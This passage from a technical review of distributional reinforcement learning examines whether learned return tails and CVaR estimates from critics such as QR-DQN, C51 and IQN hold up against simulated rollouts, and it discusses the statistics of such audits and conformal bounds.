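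The policy-gradient runs show how this can happen. That method has no critic and updates the policy using only the worst 5% of episodes in each batch. Up to half the episodes reached the target by the long path, but none of them was among the worst 5%, so they never influenced the policy. After about ten rounds, the worst episodes in most batches all returned −32, and the gradient was zero. A quantile critic does train on the successful episodes, so this explanation only partly applies to QR-DQN. Greenberg and colleagues did not compare QR-DQN's predicted tails with actual returns.

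CeSoR, their own method, starts by optimizing the mean return and gradually lowers the risk level. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with a guard. The method worked well in the maze, but it requires control over the training environment.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, try to avoid blindness to success without such control. They maximize a weighted sum of two equivalent expressions for CVaR,

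$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[F_Z^{-1}(\beta)\big].$$

The algorithm estimates the gradient of the first term from the worst episodes, as before. For the second term, it uses a quantile function learned from all the data. It can learn this function because the best achievable quantiles, unlike static CVaR, satisfy a recursion that can be solved step by step. Luo and Delage report that their method learned much faster than the ordinary CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed other methods in tasks where they could verify risk-averse behaviour.

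The two terms are equal only if the learned quantiles are exact. The second term adds bootstrapping errors, in proportion to $\omega$, to a method that was free of them. The underlying recursion also maximizes over actions at every quantile level, which creates a selection effect at each level. The policies were better in the tasks tested, which suggests that the benefit of the additional data outweighed these errors.

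### Tasks where no method controlled the tail

Tetteh and Fleming also asked when the tail of episode costs can be controlled at all. Several methods controlled it for the robots with speed limits, but none kept the 10% CVaR of cost within the limit of 25 on navigation tasks with many hazards. Five standard algorithms that constrain the mean cost had tail costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Stronger constraints, including a critic with 32 cost quantiles and a CVaR penalty, did not help. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

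Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On Walker2d, OQ-SAC kept 99.5% of episodes within the limit, with a high median return. On the navigation task PointButton1, at most 7% of its episodes were both safe and rewarding. CVaR also seemed to rise with the number of hazards. In single training runs on another navigation task, it was 41 with one hazard, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the limit, but CVaR was still 116.

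A more accurate critic cannot produce a rewarding policy with a safe tail if the task has none, but the navigation results do not show that this was the problem. On PointGoal2, one standard algorithm averaged a return of about zero with a CVaR of 475. A robot that stood still away from the hazards would presumably get the same return at no cost, so the algorithm seems to have missed an available safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming did not check whether the critics' tail estimates caused this.

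### When a biased tail still gives the right choice

An agent does not need accurate CVaR estimates to rank actions correctly. If the true values are $C_1>C_2$ and the errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, it chooses the better action whenever

$$e_2-e_1<C_1-C_2 .$$

Errors shared by both actions cancel when the policy compares their estimates. This probably explains why IQN always found the better policy in the Machine Replacement test of Groom and colleagues, even though its average tail error of 5.3 was larger than the gap of about 1.6 between the two policies' CVaRs.

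Pessimism can improve choices if it is greatest where data are scarce. Suppose the robot adds one imaginary fall to the record of every ramp. After 100 trips without a fall, a ramp's estimated CVaR is then 5 instead of 10, so the robot takes the corridor even if no fall has been recorded on any of the ten ramps. It chooses a ramp only after at least 250 trips without a fall, and a ramp with a 2% chance of a fall on each trip has only a 0.6% chance of reaching 250 trips without one. Lowering every estimate by 5, including the corridor's, would not have changed the robot's choice, because the ranking would have stayed the same.

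This kind of pessimism works only if the agent has a safe alternative with an acceptable return. In Greenberg's maze, the two agents with a mean and a CVaR of −32 avoided large payments but never reached the target. The pessimism must also fade as evidence accumulates. The ramp with a 0.1% chance of a fall is better than the corridor, but the robot would need at least 250 trips to learn this, and an agent that always follows its current estimates never makes them. Someone must have the robot make those trips deliberately or accept the corridor's lower return.

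## Testing learned tails against simulated outcomes

If a simulator can save and restore its state, researchers can measure how accurate a learned tail is by restarting from the same state thousands of times, following the policy to the end, and comparing the returns with the critic's prediction. Comparing only the means is not enough. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) show that a critic trained with one objective can predict a collapsed distribution whose mean is about as good as that of critics that fit the distribution well.

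*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, July 2026), which has also appeared as *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, seems to be the most thorough check of this kind. It covers 33 agents trained with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN on the small MinAtar versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Prasad tested whether two actions really differ in risk when the critic predicts that they do.

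### The excess Wasserstein gap

For the two actions with the highest predicted means, Prasad takes the Wasserstein distance between their return distributions and subtracts the difference between their means:

$$\Delta=W_1(Z_1,Z_2)-|\mu_1-\mu_2| .$$

If one action's quantiles are at least as high as the other's at every level, the two terms are equal and $\Delta$ is 0. CVaR then ranks the actions the same way at every risk level. If the quantile functions cross, $\Delta$ is positive, and a risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral agent may prefer different actions.

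For example, the delivery robot's corridor returns 8 or 10 with equal probability, and its ramp returns −40 with probability 0.02 and 10 otherwise. Over the lowest 2% of levels, the corridor's quantiles are 48 higher, which contributes 0.96 to the distance. Between 2% and 50%, the ramp's quantiles are 2 higher, which also contributes 0.96. The means are equal, so $\Delta$ is 1.92.

$\Delta$ measures how the shapes of two distributions differ, which is related to, but not the same as, the accuracy of extreme quantiles. Suppose one action always returns 10, while another returns 5 with probability 1% and slightly more than 10 otherwise, so that the means are equal. The 1% CVaRs are 10 and 5, but $\Delta$ is only 0.10. If the low return has a probability of 0.1%, $\Delta$ drops to 0.01. An error that affects both actions equally, such as leaving the same accident out of both predictions, does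 not show up in $\Delta$.

### How the audit worked

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states, ranked them by the predicted $\Delta$, and picked 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Prasad then ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions. Each rollout restarted the game from a saved copy, forced the action, and then followed the agent's usual policy for up to 1,000 steps. The games are random partly because of *sticky actions*, meaning that 10% of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

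Two tests compare the simulations with the predictions:

- A difference is *confirmed* if the simulated $\Delta$ is larger than chance would produce. To find out what chance produces, Prasad repeatedly split one action's rollouts into random halves and computed $\Delta$ between the halves.
- A prediction is *refuted* if it is larger than the simulations can plausibly support. Prasad resampled the rollouts 500 times with the statistical bootstrap and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values as the limit.

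Both tests include a correction for the number of states tested, which aims to keep the share of false findings at 10% or less.

The confirmation test does not use the critic's prediction, so it shows only that a real difference exists. The refutation test can reject only predictions that are too large, so a critic that predicts no difference where there is a large one cannot fail it. The refutation rate therefore counts false alarms but not missed losses.

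### Results on the three games

| Critic | Game | Refuted, top 2% of ranking | Refuted, rest | Correlation with simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
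| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

The QR-DQN figures come from five training runs per game and the others from three. Depending on the critic and the game, the simulations refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predictions. They confirmed no real difference in any of the 1,617 states. Nine states passed the confirmation test in single QR-DQN runs, but none passed after the correction across all runs of a game.

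The clearest failures are in Breakout states where the ball is already lost and the outcome is certain. The predicted distributions for the two actions still crossed in these states, with a $\Delta$ of up to 0.44. If the predicted means are equal, a gap of that size can correspond to a difference of up to 2.2 in CVaR at 10%. Prasad audited 70 Breakout states from the top of the QR-DQN ranking, and 14 were of this kind.

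More training did not lower the refutation rate. In Breakout, the rate at the top of the ranking stayed between 81% and 88% while the average score rose from 8.6 after 500,000 steps to 14.4 after three million. The average predicted $\Delta$ at the top of the ranking grew from 0.135 to 0.181. Across all 33 agents, the final score was practically uncorrelated with the refutation rate.

Prasad also audited two ready-made QR-DQN agents, one for the full Atari version of Breakout and one for Seaquest. The simulations refuted all 14 of the strongest Breakout predictions, which averaged 0.184 against a simulated gap of 0.000. In Seaquest they refuted only two of 14, because most of the predictions were too small to test. Both agents had trained without sticky actions and faced them only in the audit, so their critics could not have learned about this source of chance. Prasad tried to train agents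 with sticky actions on the full games, but they did not reach competitive scores and were not audited.

### Shuffled predictions

The refutation rate is 84% at the top of the ranking and 20% below it, but this difference does not establish that the critic is least reliable where it predicts the most risk. The simulations can refute only predictions that exceed the measurement noise, so small false predictions go undetected. Any critic whose predictions are unrelated to the truth would show the same decline.

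Prasad checked this by shuffling each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its 49 states and rerunning the tests, 1,000 times in all. The average refutation rate among the top predictions was 81% when shuffled and 79% for the real ones, a difference easily explained by chance. The high rate therefore mostly reflects the size of the top predictions and is not evidence that they fall on especially bad states. The near-zero correlations also do not support the claim in the paper's heading that confidence "anti-correlates" with truth.

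Prasad concludes that the critics place their strongest predictions no better than chance, but this conclusion depends on whether there were real differences in risk to find. If the true gap is close to 0 in every state, shuffling can hardly change the refutation rate, and the correlation reflects only noise. Even a critic that was very good at finding real differences would look no better in such a game. The audit shows that these critics predict differences in risk that do not exist. It cannot show whether they would also miss real differences in games like these, because it found none.

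### Environments with known risks

To check that the method can detect real differences, Prasad built a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same mean, which pays $0.5+g$ or $0.5-g$ with equal probability. The size $g$ ranges from 0 to 2, and the observation shows it for every gamble. The same audit of three QR-DQN agents confirmed a difference in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had no gamble. The correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was 0.92, and choosing by the critic's CVaR gave the safer action at least 99% of the time.

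A version with smaller gambles gives a closer look at the critic's accuracy:

| Size of gamble $g$ | States confirmed | Simulated gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 10 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 9 of 9 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 24 of 25 | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 93 of 93 | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The audit confirmed 96% to 100% of the real differences at every size, which shows that the simulations and statistics work. The critic ranked the gambles well, with a correlation of 0.89, but on average it understated their risk by half or more. This error would affect an agent that compares CVaR with a fixed limit, but it may not affect one that only compares two actions.

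Four states with gambles of 0.4 were both confirmed and refuted, because the difference was real but the critic's estimate of it was too large. This contradicts Prasad's claim that a state can never be both.

Every gamble in this corridor is an even bet with an immediate outcome, so the corridor doesn't test rare losses. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) built an environment that does. Its risky action leads to a catastrophe with a known probability of 0.2%, 0.5% or 1%, either immediately or two steps later. They compared their own critic, SVDRL, which learns a smoothed density and generates samples from it, with critics that represent a return distribution by 128 equally weighted points.

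When the catastrophe had a probability of 0.5% and came two steps later, the point-based critics' estimates of that probability were off by a factor of more than 100, and SVDRL's by a factor of about 1.2. A critic with 128 points can give such an event a probability of either 0 or 0.8%. But SVDRL got the severity wrong. Its error in CVaR at the 0.1% level was 6.9, while one of the other critics reached 0.30 with 2,048 points. SVDRL spreads a rare, distant loss over far too wide a range, even when it trains directly on samples from the true distribution.

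### Acting on the predicted tail

Prasad also tested whether the critics' CVaR estimates lead to safer choices. The test used states in the top 2% of the ranking for which the simulations showed a clear difference in 10% CVaR between the two actions. The table gives the percentage of these states in which each rule picked the safer action.

| Game | QR-DQN: by CVaR | QR-DQN: by mean | C51: by CVaR | C51: by mean | IQN: by CVaR | IQN: by mean |
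|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81 | 44 | 65 | 71 | 79 | 42 |
| Seaquest | 34 | 63 | 28 | 56 | 51 | 49 |
| Asterix | 52 | 48 | 36 | 57 | 47 | 73 |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's estimates helped a lot. Choosing by estimated CVaR gave a true CVaR that was on average 0.20 below that of the best choice, compared with 1.36 below when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, choosing by estimated CVaR was worse than choosing at random. The shortfall was 0.65, more than twice that from choosing by the mean. Prasad found no rule for predicting which case applies.

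The samples are small, with 27 states for QR-DQN in Breakout and Asterix and 35 in Seaquest. The Seaquest result is only just significant at this risk level ($p=0.045$) but is much clearer for CVaR at 25% ($p=0.0008$).

CVaR differs clearly in states where the audit could not confirm any difference in risk. In these states, one action may be better at every quantile level, which changes CVaR but leaves $\Delta$ at 0, or the tails may differ by too little probability to show up in $\Delta$. If one action is often better at every level, the decision test partly measures how well a critic identifies the better action overall. Errors in the estimated means would then also explain why choosing by them could go wrong so often in Breakout, since accurate means would identify an action that is better at every level.

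### Three attempted repairs

Training an agent to choose actions by CVaR did not make its learned tail more accurate. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents that used CVaR at 25% to choose actions and build training targets, and audited them under that policy. The simulations refuted 98% of the strongest predictions in Breakout, 95% in Seaquest and 88% in Asterix, and again confirmed none.

Averaging the quantile functions of five critics lowered the refutation rate from 95% for a single critic to 81% in Breakout and 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit also confirmed a real difference in eight Breakout states. Because the confirmation test does not use the prediction, this result shows that the ensemble's policy and ranking led to states with real differences, but not that the ensemble correctly predicted the size of those differences.

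For the third repair, Prasad fitted the best increasing function from predicted to simulated gaps on some states and applied it to the others. In the corridor environments, the corrected predictions still identified at least 98% of the real differences. In the MinAtar games, the correction lowered the refutation rates to between 11% and 37%, but only by shrinking the strongest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size. Prasad concludes that the critics lack information, because the correction would have fixed a simple error of scale.

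The MinAtar half of that argument is weaker than it looks. If the true gaps are all about 0, shrinking every prediction towards 0 is correct, and no recalibration could do better. The result therefore can't distinguish an uninformative critic from a game with almost no gaps to predict. Repeating the experiment in a game where some actions have a higher mean return but a worse lower tail would separate the two explanations.

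Before the critic was trained directly on simulated returns, the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and simulated returns was about 2.1, far larger than the typical $\Delta$. This training reduced the distance to 0.45 on the states used for training and to 1.1 on other states, but the share of refuted predictions on those other states rose from 25% to 33%. The difference between two actions is small compared with the errors in each prediction, so a critic can predict both actions' returns more accurately and still get the difference wrong.

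### How far the evidence extends

The audit is a single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a reply. Prasad has released the code, trained agents and raw returns, and the MinAtar training and audits cost less than nine dollars of computing time, so the work should be cheap to check. The tests cover three algorithms on three small games, plus one ready-made agent for each of two Atari games. Prasad does not extend the conclusions to continuous control, offline training or critics designed for calibration, such as the one Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) propose in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*.

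Haußmann and Kandemir's comparison on four simulated robots comes closest to independent evidence. They froze each trained policy and compared its critic's predictions with simulated returns. In the table, a spread ratio of 1 means the predicted standard deviation equals the simulated one. The last two columns show how many simulated returns fell inside IQN's central 80% interval, before and after removing the error in the mean.

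| Robot | Spread ratio: IQN | Spread ratio: SVDRL | Inside IQN's interval | After removing the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5% | 97% |
| Walker2d | 4.9 | 1.3 | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 | 3.0 | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 | 0.7 | 27% | 85% |

IQN's distributions were too wide for all four robots, but most returns still fell outside their central 80% because the distributions were also in the wrong place. For HalfCheetah, the predicted mean was typically 74 too low. These agents train two critics and build targets from the lower one, which biases the mean. When a distribution is both too low and too wide, its lower tail is much too pessimistic.

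So false spread isn't limited to MinAtar. But the comparison does not replicate the audit, because it examines the whole distribution for one action at a time instead of the difference between two actions. Haußmann and Kandemir were also promoting their own critic, and they chose its configuration separately for each robot. The very large ratios may partly reflect policies whose returns hardly vary, which makes a modest absolute error large in relative terms.

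### Running such a test

Prasad's first two audits gave convincing but wrong results, for reasons that could affect anyone who restarts a simulator.

In the first audit, every saved copy of the game included the state of its random number generator, so all rollouts from a copy produced the same future. As a result, every state looked free of risk and every predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed the mistake because a game with randomly appearing objects had become deterministic. Giving every rollout a new random seed solves the problem. Rollouts from a state where chance clearly plays a role should then differ, which is quick to check.

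The second audit made the opposite error. Prasad counted every measured $\Delta$ above 0.05 as real, and so treated two-thirds of the predictions as confirmed, but sampling noise alone can produce gaps that large. The measured $\Delta$ between two samples from the same distribution is almost never exactly 0, since random differences make their quantile functions cross. In one Breakout state whose returns had a standard deviation of 2.3, two samples of 200 rollouts differed by 0.07 on average and by more than 0.22 in one case out of 20.

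This noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts. With 2,000 rollouts, the audit could detect gaps above roughly 0.07. In a state with equally noisy returns, detecting the 0.01 gap from the earlier example would take about 49 times as many, or nearly 100,000 rollouts per action.

The probability of seeing a 1% event at least once in $n$ independent rollouts is $1-0.99^n$, which first reaches 95% at $n=299$. A 0.1% event needs 2,995 rollouts for the same chance. Estimating an event's probability precisely takes many more rollouts than seeing it once. For a 1% event, the estimate has a relative standard error of 58% with 299 rollouts and 22% with 2,000, and getting it down to 10% takes 9,900.

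The choice of statistical method matters just as much. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band around the observed distribution function that contains the whole true function with 95% probability. Its half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.030 for 2,000 rollouts, or about 3 percentage points on each side. The band therefore cannot distinguish a level of 1% from 0% or 4%, and it gives no lower limit for the 1% quantile at all.

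A test of one quantile can be much sharper. When returns are continuous, the number of the 2,000 returns that fall below the true 1% quantile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. This number is between 12 and 29 with 95% probability, so the interval from the 12th to the 30th lowest return contains the true quantile with the same probability. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, those two returns are typically about 25.1 and 21.7 below the mean, and the true quantile is 23.3 below it. If a critic's 1% output falls outside the interval, the test rejects it at the 5% significance level. For the 0.1% quantile, 2,000 rollouts give only an upper limit, since there is a 14% chance that none of the returns falls below the quantile.

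If an accident separates returns into two groups, testing the accident's probability is better than testing the quantile. Suppose the true chance of a fall on the ramp is 1%. In 2,000 trips, the 12th lowest return would usually be −40 and the 30th lowest 10, so the interval for the quantile would run from −40 to 10. But with 20 falls in 2,000 trips, the interval for the probability of a fall is about 0.6% to 1.5%. One can compare this directly with the probability that the critic gives to −40.

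Testing many states requires a correction like the one Prasad used, because at the 5% level an audit of 49 states would produce two or three false alarms even if the critic were perfect. The states should also come from the whole ranking, because the selection effect makes the top-ranked states unrepresentative. Since Prasad's raw returns are public, anyone could apply the binomial test to the same agents without running a new simulation.

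### What conformal methods guarantee

Researchers without a simulator that can restart from a chosen state can still compare predictions with the outcomes of recorded episodes. *Conformal prediction* uses the size of past errors to put an interval around new predictions. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) applied it to predicting a new policy's reward from data collected by another policy. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to tasks without a fixed end.

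Gan and colleagues train a critic on part of the data and keep the rest for calibration. For each calibration state, they add up $k$ observed rewards and complete the return with a random draw from the critic's prediction $k$ steps later. They measure how far this return is from the predicted mean. If 90% of the distances are below 5, the interval for a new state is its predicted mean plus or minus 5. They sample the calibration states with weights that correct for differences between the old and new states or policies.

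As the calibration set grows, the probability that the interval contains the true return is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{\bar e_w}{2}-\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W_1]} .$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage, $\bar e_w$ the average error in the weights, $L$ an upper limit on the density of returns, and $\bar W_1$ the critic's largest Wasserstein error over all states. Suppose the weights are exact, $L$ is 0.25 and the Wasserstein error is 0.5. With $k=5$, the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 90% interval is 61% at a discount factor of 0.8 and 41% at 0.99. Longer stretches of observed rewards improve the guarantee, but they make the weights harder to estimate when the two policies differ.

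In practice, the method did better than this bound. In two small environments with a discount factor of 0.8, Gan and colleagues reached coverage close to 90% over 50 repetitions, while intervals taken directly from a quantile critic covered too few returns.

The guarantee applies to the average over states and to both ends of the interval together, so it constrains the lower tail only weakly. Suppose half the test states lead to the corridor and half to the ramp, and the critic correctly predicts a mean of 9 for both. The return is exactly 1 away from the mean in 99% of cases, so the 90% interval is 8 to 10 in every state. This interval contains 99% of the returns, more than the required 90%, but all the returns it misses are falls.

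The theorem does not apply to this example because it requires returns with a bounded density. Gan and colleagues call that condition unnecessary for discrete returns, but another condition has to replace it. If the return is always 10 and a tiny error in the critic makes the interval end at 9.99, coverage falls to 0.

Prasad doubts that corrections of this kind can help if the critic is uninformative. This is a fair objection to recalibrating the critic's own output, but a weaker one to conformal intervals based on complete observed returns. These intervals keep their coverage even if the critic is uninformative, although they may become too wide to guide any decision.

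Other methods give a limit on CVaR itself. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, calibrate a decision rule so that its CVaR stays below a target with a chosen probability. Their bound adds a safety margin to the average penalty measured on $n$ independent calibration examples. For losses between 0 and 1, a list of $T$ candidate thresholds in that range and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the margin is

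$$\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on one-step decisions about aiming a radio antenna, with 12,000 calibration examples, 30 thresholds and a target of 0.25 for the CVaR of the worst 20%. These settings give a margin of about 0.08. Their rule met the target in all 500 trials, while a rule based on a single quantile missed it in 53% of them. The trials used different test data but the same calibration set, so they do not show how often calibration itself would fail.

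The same calculation works for reinforcement learning if each example is a complete, independent episode under a fixed policy, but it needs many more episodes in the far tail. For the worst 1% of outcomes, 12,000 episodes give a margin of 1.6, which is larger than the range of losses. Reducing the margin to 0.08 would take 4.8 million episodes.
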